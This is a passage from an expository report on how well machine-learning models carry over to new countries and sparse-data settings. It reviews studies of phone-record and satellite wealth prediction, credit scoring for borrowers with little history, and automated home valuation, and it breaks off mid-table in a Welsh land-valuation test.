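### Earlier tests with phone records

Ten years earlier, research on phone data had found much larger losses. *Machine Learning Across Cultures* (Khan and Blumenstock, 2016) used records from one operator each in Ghana, Pakistan and Zambia to try to predict who would use mobile money, a service for making payments by phone. Each country's sample had 10,000 customers who only made calls or sent texts, 10,000 who had used mobile money at least once and 10,000 who used it every month. The model used 10 days of phone activity to predict each customer's group over the following three months.

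When tested in the country where it was trained, the model beat a naive baseline by 55% in Ghana but only 18% in Pakistan. If the baseline was a guess between two groups of equal size, those figures correspond to accuracies of about 78% and 59%. The model trained in Ghana did poorly in both Zambia and Pakistan. Different rates of adoption cannot explain this, because the researchers had made the groups the same size in every country.

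Khan and Blumenstock suggest a partial explanation for the weak result within Pakistan. Customers there often top up their phone credit through mobile money, and anecdotally, shopkeepers commonly make the transaction for them. If so, a mobile-money record in Pakistan may show only that someone bought credit in a shop, while elsewhere it shows that the customer uses the service. This would be measurement shift in the label. It does not show in the call records, so recognizing it required knowledge of how Pakistani shops work.

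In *Estimating economic characteristics with phone data*, Blumenstock (2018) used phone records to estimate people's wealth. He surveyed 856 phone users in Rwanda in 2009 and 1,234 in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2016, and trained a model for each country on about 350 measures of each person's phone use. The Rwandan model explained 33% of the variation in wealth within Rwanda (R² = 0.33), and the Afghan model did about as well within Afghanistan. When he applied each model to the other country, the Rwandan model explained 5% of the variation among Afghans and the Afghan model explained 7% among Rwandans.

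Blumenstock gives an example of how the same behaviour can mean different things in different places. In many countries, people ask for a call back by ringing someone and hanging up before they answer. The person expected to call back, and pay, is often the richer of the two. Where this custom does not exist, the number of missed calls is a poor indicator of wealth.

The Rwandan and Afghan samples differ in more than country. Only about 10% of Rwandans were on the phone network in 2009, while the Afghan sample consisted of male heads of household in two provinces. The wealth index was also computed separately in each country, so the same possessions could count for more in one than in the other. Both phone studies applied a model in a new country without adapting it, and Khan and Blumenstock expected better methods to improve on this.

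### Wealth maps from satellite images

Models that use satellite images have lost less accuracy across borders than models that use phone records. Researchers train a model to predict surveyed wealth from images of a place, and then use it to map wealth where no survey was done. The surveys usually measure wealth as an index of household possessions.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) includes a test on 19,669 survey sites in 23 African countries. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.868 on validation sites in the training countries and 0.830 in ten countries that were new to the model. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variance in surveyed wealth explained by a linear fit to the predictions fell from about 75% to 69%, a loss of 6 percentage points. The result for the new countries pools all ten, so it could hide one where the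 model did badly.

In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) used data from 42,993 survey sites in 34 African countries. When they left the target country out of the training data, the squared correlation stayed above 0.65, compared with 0.68 for models trained within a single country. Absolute wealth levels were harder to predict than rankings.

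Correlation is unaffected when every prediction is too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose three villages have wealth scores of 20, 30 and 40, and a model predicts 30, 40 and 50. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is 10 points too high. R² does account for this error. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true scores' squared distances from their average, here 1 − 300/200 = −0.5. A negative R² means that predicting the true average for every village would have been more accurate.

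Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on all the countries together, including the target. Its R² was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for single-country models. One model for the whole continent was therefore about as good as a separate one for each country, but adding foreign data did not measurably improve predictions where local data were already available. The anaemia study suggests that pooling is more useful where local data are not available.

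### Why the maps narrow the gap between rich and poor

Even in their source market, these maps tend to overstate the wealth of the poorest places and understate that of the richest. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trace this to training, which usually minimizes the average squared error. A model trained this way predicts the average wealth of all places whose images look alike. A very poor village looks like other villages, most of them less poor, so its prediction is too high. The prediction for a very rich neighbourhood is too low for the same reason.

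They describe the pattern with a straight line:

predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m + noise

where m is a constant and k is at most 1. A smaller k means stronger compression. For a model that predicts this average perfectly, k equals R². The slope k is the covariance of predicted and true wealth divided by the variance of true wealth. Since the errors of such a model are unrelated to its predictions, the covariance equals the variance of the predictions, and dividing that by the variance of true wealth gives R².

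Suppose R² is 0.75 and the average score is 32 on an index from 0 to 100. Predictions for a village with a true score of 10 will average 32 + 0.75 × (10 − 32) = 15.5, and those for a neighbourhood with a true score of 80 will average 68. Predictions for a village with a true score of 17 will average about 21, so if the poverty line is 20, the village is poor but the map shows it above the line.

These numbers are close to those of a real model. The model in *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reached an R² of 0.75 on roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, similar to the best published results. Yet with a poverty line of 20, it misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it. Both compression and ordinary noise contribute to these errors.

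Compression also distorts evaluations of aid programmes. If k is 0.75, a programme that raised wealth by 4 points will appear on the map to have raised it by 3. The simplest correction in the 2025 paper subtracts m from each prediction and divides the result by k. This restores the gap between rich and poor on average, but also magnifies the noise, by a third when k is 0.75.

The correction's k and m come from surveyed places that the developers kept out of training. Both can change at a border, and a new country may have no survey for re-estimating them. A model with little information is also likely to shift its predictions towards the average of its training countries. If the new country is poorer than all of them, the map will probably overstate its overall wealth, which fits the difficulty Zheng and colleagues had with levels.

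### Does a good home score carry over?

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt compared many types of model on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in fields such as finance, education and health, each with a source population and a different target population. Models that were more accurate on the source population were also more accurate on the target population, and the relationship was roughly linear. On this evidence, a developer with no local outcome data should start with the model that is most accurate on the source population.

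The rule has exceptions, such as the move from California to Puerto Rico described earlier. In the anaemia study, the model with the best average at home was rarely the best abroad. A trend across 15 tasks does not guarantee the right choice of model for a particular pair of countries.

Gardner and colleagues also found that accuracy fell most where the frequency of the outcome had changed most. A change in this frequency is therefore a useful warning. It does not establish that the cause is label shift, which is comparatively easy to correct, because covariate shift and concept shift can also change the frequency, as they did in the lending example.

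Some robust training methods in TableShift narrowed the gap between home and target accuracy, but they also lowered accuracy at home. A narrower gap does not by itself make a model better. For example, a model that scores 72% at home and 68% abroad has a smaller gap than one that scores 80% and 70%, but the second is more accurate in both places.

### What to compare an imported model with

A lender or health service in the target market has to choose between the imported model and whatever else it could use there. The right comparison is therefore with the best local alternative, rather than with the model's accuracy in its home market, which is not one of the options.

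In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) used data on 459,842 students in 65 countries from the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey and test of school students. They trained a model on American students to identify the top tenth in science from answers about family, school and attitudes. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of top students the model finds and the share of other students it correctly leaves out, so guessing scores 50%.

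The American model was 71.6% accurate in the United States and 60.2% accurate on average across the countries, ranging from 74% in Sweden to 50% in Indonesia. Its accuracy tended to be lower in countries with a lower Human Development Index, the United Nations' combined measure of income, health and education (a correlation of 0.86). On these figures alone, achievement in poorer countries might simply be harder to predict, perhaps because events such as power cuts interrupt learning.

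Li and colleagues tested this by training a model in each country on its own students. The local models were significantly more accurate than the American one, and their accuracy was unrelated to the development index, so the loss came from transferring the model. Enjoyment of science and personal aspiration were strong predictors in the United States but weaker in poorer countries, where it mattered more whether a student ate dinner. A small part of the loss may come from the study's design, because the researchers filled in missing answers abroad with American medians, as a user who knew nothing about the target country would have to.

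The anaemia study shows the opposite case. Importing a logistic model lost much less accuracy in Liberia than in Armenia, even though the imported model's AUC was lower in Liberia. In Liberia, the imported model reached an AUC of 0.594, compared with 0.608 for the best local model. In Armenia, the figures were 0.634 and 0.764. The imported model even had a higher AUC than the local logistic model in Liberia, although the uncertainty in the two estimates is large enough that this could be chance.

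Some tasks are hard even with local data. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) trained and tested phone-based models separately in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan, where the sample came from the rural households of one province. A correlation of 0.20 means the model explained about 4% of the variation in wealth, no more than the Rwandan model had explained among a different group of Afghans. Because a local model can also score this low, the Rwandan result alone doesn't show that crossing the border reduced accuracy.

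Much of this difficulty arises because the people being compared are similar. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for national samples but only 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people, because much of a national model's accuracy comes from distinguishing urban from rural areas. An agency that imports a model with a good national score and uses it only in villages should expect a lower score, even if the villagers behave the same way as those in the source market.

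The accuracy measured in the home country can also be too high. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, mapped poverty in 13,985 small administrative areas of Sri Lanka with phone and satellite data. When they split the areas at random, neighbouring areas with similar conditions ended up in both the training and the test data. The share of the poorest quarter that the model found was 4.1 percentage points higher than when they held out whole districts. A developer who compares accuracy abroad with the random-split score will attribute to the border some loss that would also occur in a new district at home.

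Where local data is thin, there are seldom thousands of local cases to train on, so the best alternative to an imported model may be a model trained on a hundred local cases, or a simple rule. Brima and colleagues do not report how many local children a model must be trained on to outperform an imported one. In Sri Lanka, ranking areas by their brightness at night found 45% of the poorest quarter, while the full model found 83%. Old local data can be a poor substitute. Zheng and colleagues used each place's wealth in one census as the estimate for the next, ten years later, and got an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique.

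*Beyond Point Predictions*, by Pettersson and colleagues, simulated an aid agency giving cash to the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in 17 countries. The agency used satellite models trained only on other countries, with a small local survey to measure their errors. It paid neighbourhoods that were clearly poor, excluded those that clearly were not, and surveyed the rest. On average, each eligible recipient got more money than if the agency had used no model and either paid everyone or surveyed every neighbourhood first. The size of the advantage depends on the assumed budget, which was just enough to survey every neighbourhood, so doing that would have left nothing to hand out.

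## How do credit models perform on borrowers and countries with little repayment history?

A lender can lack repayment history for a single applicant or for a whole country. A person who has rarely borrowed has a thin file, and any score for that person is uncertain even if the lender holds millions of other people's records. More data about the applicant can help with a thin file, but a lender that opens in a new country may have detailed phone records for every applicant and still lack data on whether borrowers there repay their loans.

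### Why a thin file makes a score noisy

A credit bureau collects reports from lenders on each person's loans and payments. To build a score, developers take files from a past date, record who defaulted over the following months or years, and train a model to predict default from the file. The main inputs are the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, the use of available credit and the mix of account types. The developers then convert the predicted default probability p into points:

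score = a + b × log[(1 − p) ÷ p]

The constants a and b only set the scale. If 40 points double the odds of repayment and a score of 600 means odds of 15 to 1, a score of 640 means odds of 30 to 1.

Credit scores for people with little repayment history bunch around the average, because a few payments are weak evidence of how reliable a borrower is. These scores can therefore be well calibrated and still rank people poorly. Suppose half of all borrowers are careful and miss 1% of their monthly payments, while the other half are careless and miss 5%. If missed payments are independent of one another, an applicant who has made six payments without missing any has a 56% chance of being careful, up from 50%, because most careless borrowers would also have a clean record after six payments. For an applicant with two years of clean payments on each of five accounts, or 120 payments in total, the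 chance is over 99%.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this effect among US mortgage applicants. They linked credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 with property records and marketing data, and tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers counted an applicant as defaulting if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months of applying. Nearly all rejected applicants had such debts.

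The score's AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as other applicants to have only one or two accounts.

A score could also rank minorities badly because its developers fitted it mainly to the majority. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports. They then trained a separate model for each group, and in another test reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither change meaningfully changed the gap. The separate models used similar variables in similar ways, so there was little sign of concept shift between the groups. Reweighting could not help because it adds no information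 to thin files.

The researchers then sorted applicants into nine groups by the thickness of their credit files, their past defaults and whether their files included a mortgage. The AUC gap between minority and other applicants was 0.054, of which 0.025 (46%) arose because minority applicants more often had the types of file on which the score predicts poorly. For low-income applicants, the share was 53%. These shares are approximate because the AUC of a whole population is not an exact average of the AUCs of the groups within it.

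The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records from payday lenders, which often do not report to the main bureaus, did not narrow it. Blattner and Nelson found suggestive evidence that a first default is harder to predict for these groups, perhaps because their incomes are less stable. They attribute about half of the gap to the contents of the files and almost none to the choice of model.

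A lack of credit history can also perpetuate itself, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one. Using an economic model of mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise across groups would shrink the differences in approval rates by up to half.

### Scoring people by how they use their phones

A lender can score someone who has never borrowed if it has other records of their behavior. Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, tested this with phone records from a South American telecom. The company wanted to move customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which meant giving each of them about $30 of credit a month. 7,068 customers accepted the offer, and 11% defaulted, meaning they paid more than 15 days late.

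The company wanted to learn how risky different customers were, so it invited people with good bureau records, bad ones and none. The researchers therefore had outcomes for everyone who accepted, including many people whom a bureau score would have ruled out, which removed most of the selective labels problem. Some selection remained because the company invited people who used their phones more than average. The researchers could not obtain the exact rule it used to choose them.

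They turned each customer's calls and texts into about 5,500 features, typically covering 16 weeks before the switch. Some measured whether usage followed a regular cycle, since a monthly cycle may indicate a salary. The table compares models using these features with a model using bureau data. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers trained each model on customers who switched early and tested it on those who switched later.

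| Model | AUC, all customers | AUC, no bureau file | AUC, later customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau data, logistic regression | 0.565 | not possible | 0.550 |
| Phone data, logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.595 |
| Phone data, random forest | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.631 |
| Phone data, random forest fitted week by week | 0.616 | 0.630 | 0.641 |

The phone models ranked the 1,025 customers without a credit bureau file about as well as they ranked customers with one. If the company had accepted only the safer half of customers with files, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted using the bureau model and 8.3% using the week-by-week model, the most conservative of the phone models. Among customers without files who met the same phone model cut-off, 6.6% defaulted.

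The best phone model lost most of its skill on later customers, with its AUC falling from 0.76 to 0.60. One reason is that the main test split customers at random, so people who switched in the same week appeared in both the training and the test data. Suppose a passing event made customers who switched in one week default unusually often, and a holiday that week left a trace in their call records. The model could then learn to recognize the week, which wouldn't help predict next month's defaults. The week-by-week model avoids this by comparing customers only with others from the same week, and its AUC held steady.

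The test on later customers also used shorter phone histories and covered only one later period, so changes over time may not explain the whole drop in performance. This test is still closer to what a lender would face than the main test. The phone models beat the bureau model by 0.04 to 0.09 on later customers, compared with almost 0.20 for the best phone model in the main test.

The telecom later adopted a similar scoring system. The study is good evidence that phone data can make up for a short credit history when a lender has local outcomes to train on. It did not test whether such a score works in another country, and the poor transfer between Ghana, Zambia and Pakistan described earlier gives reason to doubt that it would. The results may also be specific to phone bills, since customers who don't pay lose their service. During data collection, Grissen worked for a company that develops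 alternative credit scores.

### Launching where nobody has borrowed yet

The telecom could learn from its own customers' bills, but a lender entering a new country has no such record. The lender also cannot calculate the usual importance weights, because it doesn't know which phone customers will apply.

Speakman's method is meant to predict repayment among the people who will choose to borrow when a lender launches in a new market. It uses three populations that the lender can already observe: all phone customers in the original market, the customers there who chose to borrow, and all phone customers in the new market.

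The earlier lending example shows how the three populations help. Suppose 75% of phone customers in the original market are salaried and 25% are traders. If 30% of the salaried customers and 10% of the traders borrow, borrowers are 90% salaried and 10% traders. In the new market, 25% of phone customers are salaried and 75% are traders.

The lender can now estimate who will borrow:

1. It assumes that each group in the new market will borrow at the same rate as in the original market.
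2. Salaried borrowers will then be 0.25 × 30% = 7.5% of the new market's phone customers, and trader borrowers 0.75 × 10% = 7.5%, so half of all borrowers will be traders.
3. If salaried borrowers default at 5% and traders at 20%, as in the original market, the overall default rate will be 12.5%.

If the lender had instead weighted its past borrowers to resemble all phone customers in the new market, it would have predicted 16.25%. That figure does not account for traders borrowing less often.

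With many features, the lender can do the same calculation by giving each past borrower a weight proportional to

share of new-market customers with features x ÷ share of original-market customers with features x

The rate at which people with features x borrow cancels out of the formula because the assumption makes it the same in both markets.

The calculation therefore requires that customers with the same features be equally likely to borrow in both markets and, if they borrow, equally likely to repay. The original market must also include every kind of borrower that the new market will have.

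The new market may differ in who borrows or in how reliably they repay. Traders there may have no other lender, so 30% of them might borrow instead of 10%. Traders would then make up 75% of borrowers, and 16.25% of loans would default. If the traders' default rate were also higher, at 30%, the overall rate would be 23.75%, nearly twice the forecast. The phone records would look the same in all these cases. After launch, the lender would soon see from the applications that it had misjudged who would borrow, but it would learn that it had misjudged repayment only once loans fell due.

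Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, tested how well a model trained in one East African country worked in another, using a dataset designed to resemble a real lender's records. The features included customers' airtime use and mobile-money volumes over six months. A model trained in the target country had an AUC of 0.658, an imported model 0.642, and an imported model with importance weights 0.639. The imported model ranked borrowers almost as well as the local one, and weighting did not improve it, but even the local model did only modestly better than chance.

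This result is limited evidence for launching with an imported model. The researchers already had the features of the target country's borrowers, so they did not have to estimate who would borrow. The lender in the study approves a loan only if the predicted chance of repayment is above 75%, so it needs probabilities that are accurate in the new country, and AUC does not measure that.

### Moving a model between kinds of loan

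Lenders face a similar problem when they offer a new kind of loan in their home market. According to Suryanto, Guan and Voumard in *Transfer Learning in Credit Risks*, lenders usually score applicants with rules written by experts until they have enough outcomes to train a model. Lenders charge high prices or refuse to lend during this period because nobody knows how well the rules work.

Suryanto, Guan and colleagues (2021) tested transfer learning as an alternative in *Building a Credit Risk Model using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*. They used loans made by LendingClub, an American online lender, between 2007 and 2011. Their source data were 28,813 loans for paying off credit cards and other debts, of which 14% defaulted. Their two small target portfolios were 695 medical loans, with a 15% default rate, and 1,813 small-business loans, with a 26% default rate.

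One study used a neural network, which passes its inputs through several layers of calculation. The researchers trained the whole network on the source loans, then retrained only the last layer on the target loans. In some versions, they first rescaled the source features to match the range of values in the target portfolio.

| Training method | AUC, medical loans | AUC, small-business loans |
|---|---|---|
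| Target loans only | 0.597 | 0.619 |
| Source loans, last layer retrained | 0.639 | 0.642 |
| As above, all source features rescaled | 0.462 | 0.519 |
| As above, best choice of features rescaled | 0.665 | 0.644 |

Starting from the larger portfolio helped in both cases. Rescaling every feature removed the gain and, for medical loans, made the average ranking worse than chance. Most of the damage for medical loans came from rescaling LendingClub's credit grade and the interest rate that depends on it. A given grade probably already indicated a similar level of risk in both portfolios, so changing it attached the source outcomes to the wrong grades. The best version for medical loans rescaled only the loan amount, the instalment, the borrower's income and the ratio of income to loan amount. Rescaling is therefore useful only for features whose meaning differs between the two datasets.

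The gains are uncertain. The medical portfolio contains only about 106 defaults, and the researchers compared several choices of features on the same loans, which tends to overstate the best result. They also don't report how the source model would have performed without retraining, so it is unclear how much the target loans contributed. Both portfolios came from one lender that used the same fields and had already graded every borrower, whereas a lender entering a new country has no such grades.

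### Misleading signs in the first months

A lender's early results can be misleading because the first borrowers may differ from later ones. Björkegren and Grissen point out that people who agree to phone-based scoring may differ from phone users in general, and suggest refitting the model on actual borrowers once lending begins. Refitting removes that mismatch, but advertising or a change in price can still bring in different borrowers later.

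Defaults also take time to appear. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans in its first month and doubles the number every month, and each default takes three months to appear. After four months it has made 1,500 loans, but only the first 100 are old enough to show a default. If 20 of those have defaulted, the lender's records show defaults on 1.3% of all loans, although the rate among loans old enough to show one is 20%.

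A lender that counts only loans that have ended can make the opposite error and overstate the default rate. A borrower with a three-year loan can default in the fourth month, while most reliable borrowers will still be paying. The lender can avoid both errors by comparing loans of the same age, but it has to wait for the loans to reach that age.

Applicants may also learn what raises their score. Suppose half of a lender's customers top up their phones regularly and default at 5%, while the other half do not and default at 20%. If half of the irregular customers start topping up regularly just to qualify, and their finances do not improve, the default rate among regular customers rises from 5% to 10%. This would be concept shift caused by the lender's own scoring rule. Björkegren and Grissen recommend features that are costly to fake, such as spending and travel, but they did not measure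 how often people manipulate their scores.

### The case for lending anyway

A lender that waits for a reliable local model before lending may never get one, because only loans produce repayment outcomes. Many people also have few other places to borrow. According to the World Bank's 2025 survey of financial access, 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, and 25% borrow only from them. IFC's *Cracking the Credit Code*, which uses borrower data from Africa, Asia and Latin America, argues that phone and digital-platform records can improve risk assessment.

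A lender can learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random sample of them. The sample has to be random because loan officers would pick the applicants who looked safest to them, and the data would again be unrepresentative. *Credit Scoring for Micro-Loans* (2019) describes a lender that ignores its credit score for a small share of people to collect this data. If a lender approves one in 20 of the applicants below its cut-off, each of these loans counts as 20 when it retrains the model.

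A lending trial can cost little compared with the value of what the lender learns. Suppose a lender makes 400 trial loans to traders, charging a $2 fee on each $20 loan, and defaulters repay nothing. The lender breaks even if about 9% default. If 30% default, it loses $1,840 and estimates the default rate with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If only 5% default, it earns $360 and finds customers it had been turning away.

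Repayment of small loans may overstate how reliably borrowers will repay larger ones. Digital lenders commonly offer a larger loan to anyone who repays the first, so a borrower may repay $20 mainly to qualify for $100. A model trained on $20 loans may therefore underestimate defaults on the final loan, when the borrower has less to gain by repaying.

Trial lending can also show whether borrowers benefit. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (2024) used data from a Kenyan lender that randomly approved applications it would otherwise have rejected, and found that access to the loans improved borrowers' financial well-being. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of approved and rejected applicants, who would differ in many other ways. But it comes from one lender, and borrowers who defaulted could have been seriously harmed even if borrowers benefited on average.

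Defaulting can harm borrowers with little repayment history for much longer than the loan lasts. A South American telecom cancelled the service of customers who paid more than 15 days late and reported them to the credit bureau. For many, this was their first entry in the bureau's records. A recorded default can also make a person harder to assess later. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the credit score had an AUC of 0.82 among people with no past default and 0.72 among those with a severe one.

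A lender's profits are a poor guide to whether it is lending too much. A lender that charges a 10% fee breaks even when about 9% of borrowers default, while one that charges 50% breaks even at about 33%. A lender whose credit scores are imprecise can therefore stay profitable by charging reliable borrowers enough to cover the losses from those who default. Reported default rates of up to 40% on Kenyan digital loans suggest that this is a practical concern.

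The evidence favors small random trials over refusing everyone or lending widely on an imported score. A trial limits the number of people who can be harmed before the lender knows the local default rate. The loans should be small enough for borrowers to repay from their ordinary income, since the lender is approving people its own model predicts will struggle.

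## How do automated valuations perform where few properties are sold?

A mortgage lender needs to know what a home would sell for, because it recovers its money after a default by selling the home. An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates this price without an appraiser's judgement. It learns from past sale prices, so it has few prices to learn from where few homes are sold.

### How an AVM uses comparable sales

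Many AVMs use an appraiser's usual method. They find recent sales of similar homes nearby, called comparables, adjust each price for differences from the home in question, and average the results. Other AVMs fit a single model to all sales at once, but they also rely on sales of similar homes.

Having few comparables matters less than one might expect, provided they are good ones. Suppose sale prices scatter by about 10% around market value because some sellers are in a hurry and some buyers bargain well. If an AVM averages n comparables and adjusts each of them perfectly, its typical error is

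10% × √(1 + 1/n)

Suppose a valuation averages the sale prices of n comparable homes, and each price varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 10%. The valuation's typical error is then 10% × √(1 + 1/n). The 1 comes from random variation in the home's own sale price, and the 1/n comes from random variation in the comparables' prices. The error is 14.1% with one comparable, 11.0% with five and 10.2% with 25.

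An AVM with few local sales has to use older sales, more distant ones or less similar homes. If prices have risen by 8% a year, the price from a sale 18 months ago is about 11% below the current level. To correct for this, the AVM needs an estimate of the local trend, which also has to come from sales. Adjustments for size can be wrong too. If a comparable has 50 square metres more floor space than the home being valued, and the AVM uses a city price of $2,000 per square metre where local buyers pay $1,000, it subtracts $50,000 too much.

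These errors often push all the comparables in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them. If every adjusted price in the earlier example is 15% too high, the typical error is about 19% with five comparables and still 18% with 25.

### How to measure the error

The percentage error of a valuation is the estimate minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. Suppose an AVM values five homes with errors of −4%, +6%, −8%, +12% and +90%.

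| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median absolute percentage error | 8% |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 24% |
| Share of estimates within 10% of the price | 60% |
| Average signed error (bias) | +19% |

The last home accounts for most of the mean error but barely affects the median. It may have sold cheaply to a relative, in which case the estimate could be right about its market value. A lender should look at both figures, because the median error can be low even when a few estimates are very wrong.

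Researchers also report the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the logarithm of the price. An RMSE of 0.30 corresponds to a typical error of about 35% above the price or 26% below it. All these measures cover only homes that sold, so they may not reflect how accurate estimates are for the kinds of home that rarely come to market. Many AVMs also give a price range with each estimate.

### Rural homes in the United States

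Bogin and Shui (2019), in *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, tested several automated valuation models using data on 420,370 rural home purchases from late 2012 to early 2016. Both worked at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and their data came from appraisal reports submitted to the two companies. They trained each model on a random 80% of the homes and tested it on the rest.

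A hedonic regression, the standard method, estimates how much each feature of a home adds to its price. The researchers compared it with boosted trees and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees. They repeated the test on urban homes, and again on rural homes using only the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and storeys, the home's age, the state and the year of sale.

| Model | RMSE, rural homes | RMSE, urban homes | RMSE, rural homes with basic facts only |
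|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic regression | 0.319 | 0.346 | 0.410 |
| Boosted trees | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.411 |
| Random forest | 0.297 | 0.189 | 0.404 |

Even the best rural model had a typical error of about 35% above the price or 26% below it. The random forest was much more accurate on urban homes than on rural ones, while the other two models were slightly less accurate on urban homes. A random forest can learn fine local detail, which plausibly helps most where many similar homes have sold.

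Removing detailed information about the homes increased errors more than choosing the wrong model did. With only basic facts, all three models typically erred by about 50% above the price or 33% below it. Appraisal reports include details such as a home's condition and construction quality, many of which are missing from public records. An AVM that relies on public records in a rural area may therefore be much less accurate than the main results suggest.

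When Bogin and Shui added one urban sale to the training data for every two rural ones, the random forest's RMSE on rural homes fell from 0.297 to 0.179, while the other models became slightly less accurate. Adding twice as many urban sales brought no further gain. Bogin and Shui attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting, but it is surprisingly large for data from a different kind of market and needs confirmation before a lender relies on it.

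The researchers wanted an alternative to human appraisals, which tend to be too high. Studies they cite found that 90% to 95% of appraisals match or exceed the price the buyer has agreed to pay. In the researchers' own data, about 25% of rural appraisals were more than 5% above that price, compared with 12.7% of urban ones.

Appraisers have a reason to avoid low figures. The lender bases the loan on the lower of the appraisal and the agreed price, so a low appraisal may force the buyer to make a larger down payment. About a third of sales with a low appraisal fall through. Appraisers also have room for judgement, because they choose three to five comparable sales, adjust their prices and decide how much weight to give each. They have more room in rural areas, where there are fewer comparable sales and homes differ more.

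The study does not show that AVMs are more accurate than appraisers, because it never measures the two in the same way. A fair comparison would also be hard, since appraisers normally know the agreed price. An appraisal that repeats that price looks perfectly accurate but gives the lender no new information.

An AVM gives an independent estimate, but in rural areas that estimate may be too imprecise to check the price of a single home. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $220,000 for a home worth $200,000. The appraiser will probably confirm the price, and an unbiased AVM with a typical error of 30% cannot reliably detect the 10% overpayment either. Lenders can use such an AVM to check whether appraisals are too high on average across thousands of loans, but not to overrule an appraiser on one home.

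### Majority-Black neighbourhoods in Atlanta and Memphis

Large valuation errors in a neighbourhood do not necessarily mean that few homes sell there. *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024), published in a journal of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, compared a commercial automated valuation model's estimates with the prices of about 62,600 homes sold in the Atlanta and Memphis areas in 2018.

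The automated valuation model (AVM) did not consistently overvalue or undervalue homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods compared with majority-White ones. Whether it was less accurate in majority-Black neighbourhoods depended on the measure of error. Its average error in dollars was smaller there, but its mean absolute percentage error was 36.3%, compared with 13.8% in majority-White neighbourhoods.

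Much of this difference comes from prices. The average home sold for about $128,000 in majority-Black neighbourhoods and $329,000 in majority-White ones, so a $20,000 error is about 16% of the first price and 6% of the second. Zhu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the difference remained after controlling for various factors.

| Factors held constant | Extra error in majority-Black neighbourhoods |
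|---|---|
| County | 21.0 points |
| Also the home's price | 4.8 points |
| Also how much local homes vary in age and price | 4.0 points |
| Also income, turnover, distressed sales and similar factors | 3.6 points |
| Also the home's exterior condition | 3.5 points |

Software rated the homes' condition from aerial photographs of roofs, yards and driveways. Homes in poor condition, which were more common in majority-Black neighbourhoods, had valuation errors 4.4 points larger than similar homes in good condition. Yet adding condition to the regression barely changed the gap in errors between neighbourhoods.

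A shortage of sales does not explain the gap. About 8.8% of homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sold each year, compared with 7.5% in majority-White ones, which is roughly 200 sales a year in a typical neighbourhood of either kind. A lack of similar sold homes to compare is a better explanation for part of the gap. Prices varied more within majority-Black neighbourhoods, and in the regression that extra variation was associated with about 3.7 points of additional error.

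The researchers also trained a machine learning model, LightGBM, to predict the size of the AVM's error on each home. LightGBM is one of the tree models used in the anaemia study. Its RMSE was 40.4 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the regression. When the researchers changed the neighbourhood's recorded majority from Black to White and left everything else the same, the predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%. The more accurate model therefore showed a larger unexplained gap than the regression had.

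Zhu and colleagues suggest that historic racism could be a key factor. The unexplained gap is consistent with that, but it also includes the effect of anything else missing from the data, such as the condition of kitchens and bathrooms. Holding price constant is also debatable, because past discrimination may have lowered prices, and controlling for price may then remove part of the disparity being measured. A home that happens to sell cheaply will also have a large percentage error, however good the AVM is.

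Collecting more sales data would therefore do little to improve valuations in these neighbourhoods. Better information about each home is more promising, although exterior photographs alone did not close the gap.

### Areas held out of training in Wales

The American studies do not show how a model performs when it has no sales from the area it is valuing. The Tesseract Academy, a data science firm, tested this in *Testing Land Valuation Methodologies*, a March 2026 report for the Welsh Government. The firm removed all 9,606 sales in nine small areas from the training data, leaving about 1.45 million sales from the rest of Wales between 1995 and 2024. The project aimed to value land, but these tests measured how well each method predicted the full sale price, including any building.

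| Method | How it works | R² in the nine areas |
|---|---|---|
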